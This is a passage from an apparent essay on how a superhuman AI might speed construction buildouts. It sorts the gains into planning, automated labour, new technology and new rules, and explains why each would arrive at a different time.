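Many of the most impressive things a superhuman AI might do for a buildout are not planning gains at all.

| What the AI does | Kind of gain |
|---|---|
| Moves idle crews, orders parts sooner, catches clashes before work starts | Planning |
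| Coaches existing workers through each task | Planning |
| Produces the drawings in days instead of months | Automated labour |
| Directs robots that build day and night | Automated labour and extra equipment |
| Foresees a shortage and persuades a supplier to expand in time | Planning, followed by investment |
| Designs a plant with a tenth as many parts | New technology |
| Invents a process that doesn't need the scarce component | New technology |
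| Builds in a zone without ordinary permits | New rules |

The boundaries between planning and other kinds of gain aren't always clear. Choosing an existing floating terminal over one on land is closer to planning than inventing a new kind of terminal would be, though both change the equipment. The distinction still matters for forecasts because the gains would arrive at different times. Better planning needs only software and accurate data, so a company could start using it this year. Robot crews need millions of robots, and companies would first have to build the robot factories at today's speed. If robots then halved the remaining 22.5 months of procurement, construction and commissioning at the 48-month factory, the project would take about 15 months instead of 26.

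New designs have a similar problem. Engineers can quickly draw a plant with fewer parts, but the first one still needs new tooling, tests, and components that its suppliers have never made before, as the delays with the modules for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor showed. A superhuman designer would make fewer mistakes than Westinghouse did, and might replace most of the testing with simulation. The time saved would then depend on how closely the simulation matched the finished plant, and the builders wouldn't know that for certain until they started the plant.
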